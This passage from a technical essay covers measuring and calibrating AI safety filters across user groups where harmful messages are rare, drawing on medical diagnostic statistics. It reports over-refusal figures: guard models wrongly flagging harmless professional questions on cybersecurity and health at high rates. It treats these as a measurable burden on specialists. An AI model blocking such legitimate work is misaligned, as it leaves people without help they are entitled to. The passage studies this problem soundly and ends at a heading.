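Only the tuned method improves on using the human labels alone, and the improvement is equivalent to about 1,500 extra human labels. Every figure is large compared with the 0.1% being estimated. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) calculate when the Rogan–Gladen correction is more precise than a direct estimate from the same number of human labels. If the labeller's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85% when half the items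 are positive. The same formula gives a threshold of 99.9% when 0.1% of items are positive. None of the seven models they tested on chatbot comparisons met the condition for that task, although GPT-4.1-mini met it on an easier one.

Lee and colleagues nevertheless prefer Rogan–Gladen, because it stays accurate when prevalence differs between the human-labelled set and the data of interest, provided the labeller's error rates don't change. For example, the labeller would report 4.6% in group A instead of the true 5%, so prediction-powered inference would add 0.4 percentage points. Adding the same 0.4 points in group B would give about 0.6%, six times the true rate, while Rogan–Gladen would give the correct 0.1%. The tuned method is better when there is a random human-labelled sample from each group, but only Rogan–Gladen can work when there is none from the group of interest. It then relies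 on the labeller's error rates being the same across groups, an assumption that failed in Fiedler's biology test.

Shen and colleagues make better use of a small human-labeled sample by restricting the judge's error rates to a plausible range and estimating them separately for different levels of the judge's confidence. On toxicity and safety data, this reduced the mean squared error by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative. The restrictions add a small bias but lower the variance.

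Pinterest normally reports the rate its model measures without correction, and applies the Rogan–Gladen formula once the labeller's false positive rate reaches about a tenth of that rate. At a prevalence near 0.1%, that limit is around 0.01%. To show that a labeller stays below it, people would have to check about 30,000 benign items and find no false positives.

When an unexpected rise triggers an alert, Pinterest also has experts check the positive labels that most influence the estimate. If harm is rare, a company could routinely have experts check every positive label. The example labeller would mark about 190 of 100,000 messages from group B as harmful, and people could check them all in a day or two. Removing the 100 false positives would leave an estimated rate of 0.09%, which is too low only because the labeller missed a tenth of the harmful messages.

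## When error rates themselves differ with prevalence

Bayes' rule correctly predicts a filter's precision in a new group only if the filter's error rates are the same there. Medical teaching often assumes this. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* calls sensitivity and specificity "inherently stable" for practical purposes, and mentions only in brackets that they sometimes vary with prevalence.

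### What the arithmetic guarantees

A change in prevalence alone doesn't change a filter's error rates. If someone deleted 98% of group A's harmful messages at random, the filter would still catch about 90% of the rest. But real groups differ in more than prevalence. A group with a lower prevalence of harm usually has different members who write about different things, and its harmful messages may be subtler or cruder than another group's.

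*An ontological analysis of medical Bayesian indicators of performance* points out that sensitivity is usually defined as the share of people with a disease who test positive, without specifying which people. Ledley and Lusted, whose early work the paper discusses, assumed that sensitivity depends on the disease and would be the same in any population.

Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, work out when that assumption holds. Under label shift, groups differ only in prevalence, so their harmful items are of the same kinds, and so are their benign items. Any filter that ignores group membership then has the same error rates in every group, even if it is inaccurate. Under presentation shift, prevalence is equal but the kinds of items differ, so error rates generally differ. Even under label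 shift, error rates can differ if the filter uses group membership as an input, such as the account's country.

### What medical studies found

Usher-Smith and colleagues cite a 2013 review that checked the textbook claim that sensitivity and specificity don't vary with prevalence. It used 23 meta-analyses, each of which pooled 10 to 39 studies of one medical test (416 studies in total). The reviewers modelled sensitivity and specificity jointly, with prevalence as an explanatory variable. Prevalence was significantly associated with at least one of the two in eight meta-analyses. In all eight, specificity was lower where the disease was more common, and in two of them sensitivity was significantly higher.

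Between the lowest and highest prevalence in a meta-analysis, sensitivity or specificity changed by 0 to 40 percentage points. On average, each additional percentage point of prevalence was associated with a drop in specificity of 0.1 to 0.5 points, but sensitivity showed no consistent change.

CT scans for blood clots in the lungs showed one of the larger shifts. As prevalence rose from 25% to 82% across studies, estimated sensitivity rose from 69% to 98% and specificity fell from 97% to 58%. The likelihood ratio for a positive scan therefore fell from about 25 to 2.4. If a patient has a 30% chance of a clot before the scan, a positive result raises it to 89% using a likelihood ratio from a similar population, but to 73% using one from a population with a prevalence of 57%.

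Murad, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *The association of sensitivity and specificity with disease prevalence*, used a much larger sample of 6,909 studies from 552 meta-analyses in the Cochrane database of medical reviews. They sorted the studies in each meta-analysis into quarters by prevalence. The odds of detecting a true case were 1.47 times as high in the highest quarter as in the lowest (95% interval 1.37 to 1.58), and the odds of correctly clearing a healthy person were 0.47 times as high (0.44 to 0.51). At these ratios, a test with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity in the lowest quarter would have about 85% sensitivity and 81% specificity in the highest, so its false positive rate would rise from 10% to about 19%.

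Both teams excluded case–control studies, in which researchers choose the prevalence. Neither team showed that prevalence causes the change in error rates. Murad and colleagues couldn't account for differences in the tests' cutoffs. If doctors use lower cutoffs where a disease is common, that alone would produce the same pattern. Most of the diseases were also far more common in these studies than harm is in chatbot traffic, so the size of the effect at a prevalence of 0.1% is unknown.

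### Errors near the line

The usual explanation is the spectrum effect, in which a test performs differently on groups with different kinds of cases. Brenner and Gefeller described the mechanism in 1997. Many diseases are defined by a cutoff on a continuous trait. Doctors diagnose diabetes, for example, when fasting glucose reaches 7.0 mmol/L. A test that measures the trait imperfectly mostly misclassifies people near the cutoff, so its error rates depend on how many people are near it. Content policies also set cutoffs on continuous traits, such as the range from rudeness to threats.

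Suppose harmfulness is normally distributed with the same spread in every group, and the average is lower in groups where harm is less common. The table shows the share of each class within half a standard deviation of the policy's line.

| Prevalence | Harmful items just above the line | Benign items just below the line |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 38% | 38% |
| 5% (group A) | 68% | 8% |
| 0.1% (group B) | 83% | 0.4% |

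When harm is rare, most harmful messages are only just harmful, and very few benign messages are close to the line. A filter that misclassifies a quarter of these borderline messages and no others would have a sensitivity of 0.83 in group A and 0.79 in group B, where harm is rarer. Its false positive rate would be 2.0% in A and 0.1% in B. The usual calculation, which applies group A's error rates to group B, would predict a precision of 4% in B, when the true figure would be about 45%.

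Usher-Smith and colleagues simulated the same mechanism. Moving the average of the trait while keeping the cutoff fixed changed likelihood ratios tenfold and sensitivity and specificity by about 30%. They then simulated a population with two clusters, one clearly ill and one clearly healthy. At a prevalence of 20%, sensitivity was 98% and specificity was 99%, compared with 85% and 95% for the single bell curve. Both populations had the same prevalence, so the whole difference came from the number of people near the cutoff.

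Studies that recruit patients from a hospital and healthy people from elsewhere create this kind of gap. In a hypothetical example from the same paper, a family doctor reads a study in which a test for bacterial infection had a sensitivity and specificity of 97%. The study compared infected patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic with orthopaedic patients. At a prevalence of 10%, a positive result would be right 78% of the time. A second study, in the general population, finds a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 92%, which lowers that figure to 50%. (The 92% doesn't quite fit the paper's simulation, where specificity is already 95% at a prevalence of 20% and rises as prevalence falls.) A safety test set that combines known attacks with everyday chat is likely to make a filter look more accurate than it is for the same reason.

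### General users and specialists

Case mix doesn't have to follow prevalence as it does in the bell-curve model. Security researchers and doctors may send very little that is harmful but a lot that looks harmful. Suppose a filter flags 0.1% of clearly benign messages and 10% of borderline benign ones. Among general users, 1% of benign messages are borderline, while among specialists 30% are. The false positive rates are then

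general users: 0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 10% = 0.2%

specialists: 0.70 × 0.1% + 0.30 × 10% = 3.1%

The filter treats equally borderline messages the same way regardless of who sends them, yet the false positive rate for specialists is about 15 times as high.

Sensitivity varies in the same way. If the filter catches 95% of blatant harms and 60% of subtle ones, its sensitivity is 0.92 in a group where nine in ten harms are blatant and 0.78 in a group where half are. Suppose the first group is general users, the second is specialists, and prevalence is 0.1% in both. Precision is then about 32% for general users and 2.5% for specialists. With error rates fixed at those for general users, prevalence would have to fall roughly eighteenfold to lower precision as much.

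The assumed gap between clearly benign and borderline messages is realistic for at least one filter, Meta's Llama Guard 3. The *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) gives its average false positive rate as 0.06% on five sets of mostly ordinary queries. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), it wrongly flagged 5.2% of harmless prompts with alarming wording, such as a question about how to kill a mosquito. The second rate is nearly 90 times the first, but this ratio is only approximate because different researchers ran the two tests. Other filters have a smaller gap. Versions of the filter in *PGuard* (2026) flagged between 6% and 15% of borderline benign queries on average, and about 4% to 5% of benign text queries from real traffic.

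It is hard to predict which specialists a safety filter will wrongly flag most often. *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (2026) tests a filter called LADE on harmless professional questions. When LADE protected the language model Qwen3-8B, it wrongly flagged 12.1% of cybersecurity questions, 4.5% of health questions and 0.5% of legal questions. When it protected Llama-3-8B, it flagged no cybersecurity questions and 3.9% of health questions.

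*BingoGuard* (Yin, Laban and colleagues, 2025) reports how often several filters detected harmful responses at four levels of severity. In the privacy category, for example, the levels run from general discussion of an invasion to instructions that someone could act on immediately. Llama Guard 3 detected 10% of responses at level 1, 46% at level 2, 77% at level 3 and 75% at level 4. Its sensitivity would be 62% in a group whose harmful responses were half level 2 and half level 3, and 74% if a tenth were level 2 and the rest level 3.

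The very low rate at level 1 is partly due to a disagreement about policy. Yin and colleagues left level 1 responses out of the data they used to train their own filter to detect harm, because other policies may treat such responses as safe. A company that widened its definition of harm to include level 1 would raise prevalence and lower measured sensitivity, whereas in medicine higher prevalence goes with higher sensitivity on average.

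### Referral, faulty labels and discarded cases

Leeflang, Bossuyt and Irwig, in *Sensitivity and specificity do vary with disease prevalence*, list several reasons prevalence and error rates can vary together. Some are real differences between the people tested, while others are artefacts of how researchers ran the study. Correcting for case mix won't remove the artefacts.

Referral creates a real difference between patient populations. Patients who reach a specialist have usually already had a positive result, so more of them are ill, and the healthy ones tend to resemble the ill ones. The second stage of a two-stage filter like Anthropic's receives messages selected in a similar way. Suppose the first stage passes all harmful and borderline messages from the general users above, but only 2% of clearly benign ones. Prevalence would rise from 0.1% in all traffic to about 3% in the messages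 reaching the second stage. A third of the benign messages there would be borderline, so the second filter's false positive rate would be 3.4% instead of 0.2%. Either rate can be interpreted only if we know which messages the filter screened.

Faulty labels can create a difference where none exists. The language-model labeller from the previous section marks 90% of harmful messages and 0.1% of benign ones as harmful. If an evaluator treats its labels as the truth, and its errors are independent of the filter's, the example filter gets these results:

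| | True rate in both groups | Measured in group A | Measured in group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.43 |
| False positive rate | 1.0% | 1.5% | 1.0% |

In group B, over half of the messages that the labeller marks as harmful are really benign. The filter is right to pass them, but they count as misses, so it appears to miss more than half of the group's harm. In group A, the labeller's misses distort the results more, because the filter correctly flags many harmful messages that the labeller called benign, and these count as false positives. Having experts check the positive labels, as suggested earlier, would bring measured sensitivity in group B back to 90%.

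*Assessing Diagnostic Tests* describes the same bias in medicine. As prevalence rises, an imperfect reference standard makes measured specificity fall further below its true value, while the error in measured sensitivity shrinks. Murad and colleagues found the same pattern, but their data can't separate the effect of faulty diagnoses from that of case mix.

Human reviewers may also become less accurate when harm is rare. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* describes a study in which researchers added extra breast scans to the normal work of a practice with 14 radiologists. This raised the share of cancers from about 0.3% to 1%, and no radiologist reported noticing. The radiologists missed a larger share of the cancers than six of them did in a laboratory session where cancer was common. People who label a long run of messages from group B may likewise miss a larger share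 of the harmful ones. Mixing both groups' messages in one queue, with the group hidden, at least gives reviewers the same prevalence for both.

Finally, a test can look more accurate because the study's designers left out the hard cases. *Spectrum Bias and Individual Strengths of SARS-CoV-2 Serological Tests* removes 241 people with intermediate antibody results to demonstrate this, leaving 615 with clear-cut results. Builders of a safety test set do something similar if they discard messages on which annotators disagree. Without borderline messages, the specialists' false positive rate in the example would drop from 3.1% to 0.1%, and the two groups would look identical.

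### Standardising to a common mix

To separate the filter's behaviour from case mix, an evaluator can measure error rates within each stratum, here clearly benign and borderline benign messages, and then average them with the same weights for both groups. If 10% of the common mix is borderline, the false positive rate is

0.90 × 0.1% + 0.10 × 10% = 1.1%

for general users and specialists alike. The fifteenfold gap came entirely from the kinds of messages they send. The same method works for sensitivity, with strata for blatant and subtle harms.

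Pfohl and colleagues use a variant that keeps each group's own mix. They reweight the whole population to match a group, then compare the result with that group's actual performance. If all users' messages, reweighted to the specialists' mix, gave a rate of 3.1% but the specialists' actual rate was 5%, case mix would not explain the 1.9-point difference. In their tests on US census data, differences in recorded characteristics explained much of the performance gap between racial and ethnic groups for a model predicting income, but generally not for one predicting public health insurance.

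The choice of mix matters when the rates within strata differ between populations. Suppose the filter wrongly flags 0.1% of general users' clearly benign messages and 12% of their borderline ones, compared with 0.5% and 10% for specialists. If the mix contains 10% borderline messages, the standardised rate is lower for general users (1.3%) than for specialists (1.5%), but if it contains 30%, the rate is higher for general users (3.7% compared with 3.4%). As with a reference prevalence, the evaluator should fix the mix in advance, and should also publish the rates for each stratum.

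Standardising also increases uncertainty. A random sample of 10,000 benign messages from general users would contain about 100 borderline ones. If the filter flagged 10 of those, the 95% interval for the borderline rate would be about 6% to 17%. The common mix gives that rate ten times its natural weight, so the standardised figure could be roughly 0.6% to 1.8%. Sampling extra borderline messages from general users would narrow this range.

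The strata need labels from people who haven't seen the filter's decision. If reviewers tend to call a message borderline because the filter flagged it, the filter's mistakes will seem to come from ambiguous messages. The filter's score is also a poor substitute for a severity label. Yin and colleagues found that Llama Guard 3 gave harmful responses an average "unsafe" probability above 0.9 at every severity level. Even careful human labels are imperfect, and the annotators in that study agreed only moderately to substantially on severity.

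Strata can be too fine as well as too coarse. If one stratum is "questions about virology" and only virologists ask them, there is no other group to compare them with, so case mix will seem to explain whatever happens to virologists. Pfohl and colleagues show that this occurs whenever the content almost identifies the group. They also warn that controlling for content can hide a model's poor fit to some kinds of content. A filter that flags 10% of borderline messages may do so because its developers collected few examples of legitimate professional work. After standardisation, the groups would appear to be treated equally, even though better training data might fix the problem.

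The standardised rate also hides how many false flags specialists get. For every 200 benign messages, a specialist gets about six false flags on average and a general user gets 0.4. A standardised rate of 1.1% for both groups would not reassure the specialist, just as a virologist gained little when Anthropic relaxed its biology safeguards mainly for ordinary questions. The unadjusted rate is the one to use for measuring user burden and moderators' workload, and for deciding whether a group needs a different filter or an exemption. The standardised rate shows only whether the filter treats similar messages alike, and Pfohl and colleagues recommend reporting such controlled figures alongside each group's unadjusted rates.

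## Calibrating scores for each group

A filter that treats similar messages alike can still give scores that mean different things in different groups. When scores are calibrated for each group, 60% of the messages that score 0.60 in any group are harmful. A company can then compare each score with the level of risk that justifies a flag, and add up a group's scores to estimate how many harmful messages the group sent.

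A filter can rank messages well and still be badly calibrated. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes two models that predict the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, which other researchers compared on 2 million British patients. The models had almost the same AUROC (0.771 and 0.776), but the second overestimated risk. At the usual risk threshold of 20%, the first would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, and the second would select 206.

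### Levels of calibration

The same paper distinguishes four levels of calibration, each stricter than the one before.

| Level | Requirement | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | The average score equals the prevalence | Observed-to-expected ratio (target 1) |
| Weak | Scores are also neither too extreme nor too cautious on average | Calibration slope (target 1) |
| Moderate | Of the items that score *x*, a share *x* is harmful | Calibration curve |
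| Strong | The same holds for every combination of inputs | Not achievable in practice |

The observed-to-expected ratio is the number of harmful items divided by the sum of the scores. A ratio below 1 means the scores are too high on average. The slope is the coefficient from a logistic regression of the true labels on the log odds of the scores. A slope below 1 means high scores are too high and low scores are too low. The ovarian tumour model ADNEX predicted too few cancers, but its slope was 0.93, so the spread of its probabilities was roughly right.

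Comparing groups requires checking calibration separately within each group, a standard between the moderate and strong levels. Van Calster and colleagues recommend calibration plots for subgroups as one way to assess fairness.

### Calibrated overall, wrong in both groups

Suppose the example filter screens 100,000 messages from each of groups A and B, and its developers calibrate it on all 200,000 together. Because 70% of the flagged messages are harmful, every flagged message gets a score of 0.70. Unflagged messages get a score of 0.0026.

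| | Score | Harmful, both groups | Harmful, group A | Harmful, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 70% | 70% | 83% | 8% |
| Not flagged | 0.26% | 0.26% | 0.53% | 0.01% |
| Observed-to-expected ratio | | 1.00 | 1.23 | 0.10 |

The scores are perfectly calibrated overall, but they add up to about 4,075 in group A, which has 5,000 harmful messages, and about 1,025 in group B, which has 100. The filter has the same sensitivity and false positive rate in both groups, so the discrepancy comes entirely from the difference in prevalence.

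### Correcting for prevalence

If only prevalence differs, a short formula fixes the scores without any new labels. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, proves a version of it, and Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (2002), derive it for any number of classes. With two classes, it is easiest to use in odds form:

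corrected odds = odds of the score × (new prior odds / old prior odds)

A score of 0.60 corresponds to odds of 1.5. If the filter was trained on equal numbers of harmful and benign messages, the old prior odds were 1. In group A, the new prior odds are 1 to 19, so the corrected odds are 1.5/19 and the probability of harm is about 7%. In group B, the corrected odds are 1.5/999 and the probability is about 0.15%.

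| Score learned on balanced data | Probability in group A | Probability in group B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5% | 0.1% |
| 0.60 | 7% | 0.15% |
| 0.90 | 32% | 0.9% |
| 0.99 | 84% | 9% |
| 0.999 | 98% | 50% |

The order of messages within each group stays the same, and so does each group's AUROC.

Elkan's theorem applies to true probabilities, so the scores must first be calibrated for the old prevalence. If an overconfident filter gives a score of 0.99 to messages in a balanced test set, but only 90% of those messages are harmful, the formula turns this error of nine percentage points into a tenfold error in group B, giving 9% when the correct probability is 0.9%.

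The company also needs to know the new prevalence. Saerens and colleagues estimate it without labels. They correct every score using the old prevalence as a first guess, take the average corrected score as the next guess, and repeat until the estimate stops changing. They tested this on simulated data with a neural network trained on balanced classes. When 10% of the test cases were positive, their method's average estimate was 14.7%, compared with 18.1% for an older method, which for two classes is the Rogan–Gladen correction. Despite this error, their method raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%, close to the 94.0% achieved with the true prevalence. But an error of half a percentage point would be five times group B's prevalence, so an estimate based on labelled messages is safer for that group.

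### When more than prevalence differs

The formula assumes label shift, in which the populations differ only in prevalence. A calibration plot with log odds on both axes can show whether that assumption is plausible. A change in prevalence alone moves the whole curve up or down by a constant, and the correction moves it back to the diagonal. If the corrected curve is parallel to the diagonal but still off it, the most likely cause is a wrong prevalence estimate. A tilted or bent curve suggests that case mix differs.

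The general users and specialists from the previous section both have a prevalence of 0.1%, so the formula would leave their scores unchanged. Yet 32% of flagged messages from general users are harmful, compared with 2.5% of those from specialists. Among unflagged messages, about 0.009% of those from general users and 0.023% of those from specialists are harmful. Scores calibrated on general users would therefore be far too high for specialists' flagged messages and too low for their unflagged ones. The calibration slope for specialists would be about 0.55.

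Sometimes correcting for prevalence moves scores in the wrong direction. Van Calster and colleagues' 2019 paper describes a model for diagnosing blocked coronary arteries. Its developers used data from 18 centres where 31% of patients had the condition, and other researchers tested it in Innsbruck, where 44% did. A correction based on prevalence alone would have multiplied the model's predicted odds in Innsbruck by about 1.75. But its predictions there were already too high on average and too extreme (a calibration slope of 0.63), so the correction would have made the overestimation worse.

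The remedy is to recalibrate with labels from the group itself, by fitting

log odds of harm = *a* + *b* × log odds of the score

The prevalence correction is the special case where *b* is 1 and *a* comes from the two prevalences. Estimating *a* from local labels corrects the average whatever the reason for the error, and estimating *b* as well corrects scores that are spread too widely or too narrowly. Fitting both is similar to Platt scaling, a standard method. Temperature scaling adjusts only *b* and fixes *a* at zero, so it always leaves a score of 0.50 unchanged, even though the right value after balanced training is 5% in group A and 0.1% in group B.

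The number of labels again limits how well calibration can be checked. The 2019 paper cites a suggested minimum of 200 positive and 200 negative cases for a precise calibration curve, which in group B would again require labeling about 200,000 randomly sampled messages. For small datasets, it describes checking only the intercept and slope as acceptable. Even average calibration is uncertain when harm is rare. If reviewers find ten harmful messages where the scores predicted ten, the 95% interval for the observed-to-expected ratio runs from about 0.5 to 1.8. Sampling by score helps here too, as long as the regression uses the sampling weights.

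### A test on thirty medical imaging tasks

Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023), in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, tested these corrections on 30 public image classification tasks, including tasks using X-rays, MRI scans and endoscopy images. They trained a neural network for each task and held back 30% of the images to represent deployment. They then drew test sets from the held-back images, making the most common class between 1 and 10 times as frequent as the rarest.

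Without recalibration, calibration error grew as the classes became more unequal. Temperature scaling didn't solve the problem. One method worked consistently. It added an intercept for each class and weighted each calibration image by its class's expected prevalence divided by the old prevalence. Recalibrating from balanced data to group B, for instance, would give each harmful message a weight of 0.002 and each benign one 1.998. The method kept calibration error close to zero across the whole range of class imbalance, even when the researchers added random errors to the assumed prevalences. Choosing the most probable class then produced 25% fewer errors on average than with the original scores.

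Thresholds tuned on the development data, by contrast, didn't carry over to the new prevalences. Without recalibration, F1 on the deployment images differed from F1 on the development test set by as much as 0.46. Few researchers seem to take precautions. Of 53 papers that had used the same datasets since 2020, only one explicitly mentioned recalibration.

Godau and colleagues created the shifts by resampling images within each class, which ensured that the formula's assumption held. The study shows that the correction works when only prevalence changes, but not how often only prevalence differs between real hospitals, let alone between groups of users. A ratio of 10 to 1 is also much lower than the 999 to 1 in group B.

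### How well guard models are calibrated

Safety filters built on language models, called guard models, tend to be overconfident. *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested nine of them on 12 public datasets and measured their expected calibration error (ECE). To calculate ECE, an evaluator sorts verdicts into bands by the model's confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of verdicts in each band.

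The lowest average error was 14.4% for classifying prompts, achieved by WildGuard, and 11.4% for classifying responses. Both are poor by the paper's standard of 10%. Liu and colleagues left out commercial moderation services because their scores can't simply be read as probabilities. Error also varied widely between populations. WildGuard's error was 4.4% on one set of prompts and 33.8% on another. On responses to jailbreak attempts, Llama Guard 2's error was 5.8% for one chatbot's responses and 39.4% for another's, although some of these subsets were small.

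Simple fixes helped only a little. The researchers chose one temperature per guard model on a single dataset, XSTest, and applied it to the others, which lowered WildGuard's average error on prompts from 14.4% to 14.0%. Another method, batch calibration, divides each verdict's probability by its average in a batch of unlabelled items. On a set of harmful requests, it raised WildGuard's error from 6.3% to 30.6%. Liu and colleagues suspect that differences in prevalence caused such failures, which makes sense because the method treats a high average score as a bias to remove, even if the batch really is full of harm. In group B, it would raise the scores for harm, whereas the prevalence correction would lower them.

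A later benchmark, *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026), compares four guard models with six general-purpose language models on about 200 items, half of them harmful, from each of seven safety datasets. The guard models had an average ECE of 0.13 on datasets that didn't overlap with their known training data, compared with 0.205 for the general models. They also raised fewer false alarms, but Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of the harmful items and ShieldGemma missed 50.2%. ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm, so it would be a poor choice for a group whose harmful messages are mostly of other types, even if its average calibration were good.

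Temperature scaling was much more effective in Hu's tests, cutting the general models' ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. Hu fitted each temperature on half of the benchmark and tested it on the other half, whereas Liu and colleagues took theirs from a different dataset. The studies used different models, but the contrast suggests that calibration depends on labels from the target population. Scores from a filter calibrated on balanced data would still need the prevalence correction, so for such a filter Hu is too optimistic in concluding that fitting one temperature on held-out data is enough to make thresholds meaningful in deployment.

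Hu also calculates ECE separately for harmful and benign items. Llama-3.1-8B, which flags most items, had an ECE of 0.030 on harmful items, 0.730 on benign ones, and 0.368 overall. OLMo-2-7B, which flags few, had ECEs of 0.310, 0.063, and 0.127 respectively. Nearly all messages in group B are benign, so if the models behaved the same way there, their overall ECEs would be close to 0.73 and 0.06. OLMo would then look well calibrated despite missing 54% of harmful items.

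### Calibration error when harm is rare

A filter that gives every message in group B a score of zero, and so never flags anything, has an ECE of only 0.1%. If it gave every message a score of 0.001 instead, its ECE would be zero.

The Brier score, the average squared difference between the score and the outcome (1 for harmful, 0 for benign), has a similar problem. An uninformative filter that gives every item a score equal to the prevalence π has a Brier score of π(1 − π), which is 0.25 on a balanced set but 0.001 in group B, close to the perfect score of zero. The table compares this filter in group B with the example filter, first using the pooled scores of 0.70 and 0.0026, and then using the correct probabilities for group B.

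| Scores used in group B | ECE | Brier score | Observed-to-expected ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 for every message | 0 | 0.0010 | 1.00 |
| Example filter, pooled scores | 0.009 | 0.0051 | 0.10 |
| Example filter, correct probabilities | 0 | 0.0009 | 1.00 |

(The ECE here compares scores directly with the share of harmful messages, instead of comparing confidence with accuracy.)

With the pooled scores, messages given a 70% chance of being harmful are actually harmful 8% of the time, yet the ECE is under 1%. The ECE averages the error over all messages, and only about 1% are flagged, so an error of 62 percentage points on those messages barely affects it. The Brier score does show that the pooled scores are bad, but it differs little between a filter that catches 90% of harm and one whose scores carry no information about individual messages.

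The scaled Brier score is one minus the ratio of a filter's Brier score to the uninformative filter's. With correct probabilities, the example filter's scaled score is 0.07 in group B and 0.73 in group A, so scaling doesn't make the groups comparable. The Brier score is proper and still useful for comparing two filters on the same messages.

The observed-to-expected ratio for each group is more informative because it measures error relative to the amount of harm. In group B, it shows that the pooled scores are ten times too high. However, scores that are too high in one range can cancel out scores that are too low in another, so evaluators should also check calibration near the threshold, where errors change decisions. If the company flags messages with at least a 10% chance of being harmful, reviewers could label 400 randomly chosen messages with scores near 10% from each group. If 32 of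 the messages from group B were harmful, the observed rate would be 8%, with a confidence interval of about 6% to 11%, which is consistent with the scores. This check needs far fewer labels than a full calibration curve because harm is much more common near the threshold than in all traffic.

### Calibrating many groups at once

Users belong to overlapping groups. A filter can be calibrated for each country and each language but still be miscalibrated for speakers of one language in one country. Multicalibration requires scores to be calibrated within every group in a chosen collection. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) introduced the idea as a protection against discrimination.

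Multicalibration, which calibrates scores within each of many groups, can take many more labels than ordinary calibration. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves that the number needed grows roughly with the cube of the desired accuracy, compared with the square for ordinary calibration, so halving the error takes about eight times as many labels instead of four. The cubic rate applies when the number of groups grows as the accuracy target tightens. For a fixed number of groups, such as A and B, the rate is the same as for ordinary calibration. Multicalibration may also be hard to verify for a large collection of groups. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (2026) shows that measuring a filter's multicalibration error can take more computation than training a multicalibrated filter.

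A small group's scores can be poorly calibrated even when multicalibration error is low, because common definitions multiply each group's error by its share of the population. If a group sends 1% of messages and its scores are all ten percentage points too high, its weighted error is only 0.1 points.

*MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes a multicalibration method that Meta runs on hundreds of models, which together make more than a million predictions a second. Engineers list the relevant features, such as age and country, but don't have to define the groups. The method trains decision trees on these features and the model's current score to find regions where the score is wrong, corrects it, and repeats. It stops when another round would no longer improve predictions on held-out data.

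In live tests on 27 models that already used Platt scaling, MCGrad did significantly better on 24. For one of them, the area under the precision-recall curve rose from 0.18 to 0.24, while the Brier score only fell from 0.0117 to 0.0116. On another platform with 120 models, MCGrad reduced ECE for 86% but raised it by about 8% or more for the worst tenth. Tax and colleagues investigated some of the models that got worse and mostly found mistakes in the data setup, such as training and test sets from clearly different populations.

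As one safeguard against overfitting, MCGrad requires the sum of score × (1 − score) to reach a minimum, 20 by default, in each region that its trees correct separately. A group like B would need many labelled messages to meet this minimum. Where messages score about 0.1%, a region needs about 20,000, of which only about 20 would be harmful.

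## Setting the threshold for each group

With calibrated scores, a company knows how likely each message is to be harmful. It still has to decide what chance of harm justifies a flag, which depends on how much damage a false flag does and how much good a correct one does.

### From costs to a probability

Let *c* be the cost of flagging a benign message and *b* the benefit of flagging a harmful one, each compared with letting the message through. If a message has a probability *p* of being harmful, flagging it gains *pb* on average and loses (1 − *p*)*c*. The gain exceeds the loss when *p*/(1 − *p*) is greater than *c*/*b*, which happens when *p* is above

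*t* = *c* / (*c* + *b*)

This *t* is the decision threshold. Only the ratio of *b* to *c* matters, so the company doesn't have to assign absolute values to catching a threat or wrongly blocking a joke. If catching a threat does 19 times as much good as a false flag does damage, *t* is 1/20, or 5%, and the company accepts up to 19 false flags for each true one. A ratio of 9 gives a threshold of 10%. Doctors face a similar choice when a patient might be ill, and *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) derived thresholds for testing and treatment.

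The 10% threshold for the ovarian tumour model ADNEX comes from weighing the benefit of extensive surgery on malignant tumours against its harm to women with benign ones. According to Van Calster and colleagues, discussions with clinicians from different countries produced thresholds from 5% to 40%, equivalent to accepting at most 19 and 1.5 unnecessary operations per cancer, respectively. The right value can also vary with the patient's preferences and the health system.

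A moderation team can set its threshold by asking how many flagged messages it would be willing to read to find one real threat. If the answer is 20, *t* is 5%. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, use a similar question about biopsies for prostate cancer. They insist on settling the range of reasonable thresholds before looking at any results, because the threshold is used to judge the model and so shouldn't be picked to suit the model's results.

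The benefit *b* depends on how bad the harm is and how likely the flag is to prevent it. In an example from the same guide, a drug causes a serious side effect in 1% of patients, and the side effect is as bad as the heart attack the drug is meant to prevent. If the drug cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth, only patients with a risk above 10% should take it. If it cuts the risk by a fifth, the threshold falls to 5%. Now suppose a harm is 1,000 times as bad as a false flag. If blocking a message always prevented the harm, *t* would be about 0.1%, but if nine in ten senders could get the same help elsewhere, it would be about 1%. Anthropic applies this reasoning to software vulnerabilities. It aims to stop Claude Fable 5 from finding a vulnerability only if other widely available models can't find it.

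### One threshold, two cutoffs

The formula for *t* doesn't include prevalence, so the same threshold on a calibrated probability suits groups A and B, as long as a false flag is as serious in one group as in the other, and so is a missed harm. The equivalent cutoff on an uncorrected score depends on prevalence. The table gives these cutoffs for a filter whose scores are accurate probabilities on data that is half harmful.

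| Decision threshold | False flags accepted per true one | Raw cutoff, group A | Raw cutoff, group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 0.50 | 0.981 |
| 10% | 9 | 0.68 | 0.991 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.95 | 0.999 |

A company that uses one raw cutoff for everyone applies different standards to the two groups. For messages that score exactly at a cutoff of 0.90, it would accept about 2 false flags per true one in group A and 111 in group B.

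### Net benefit

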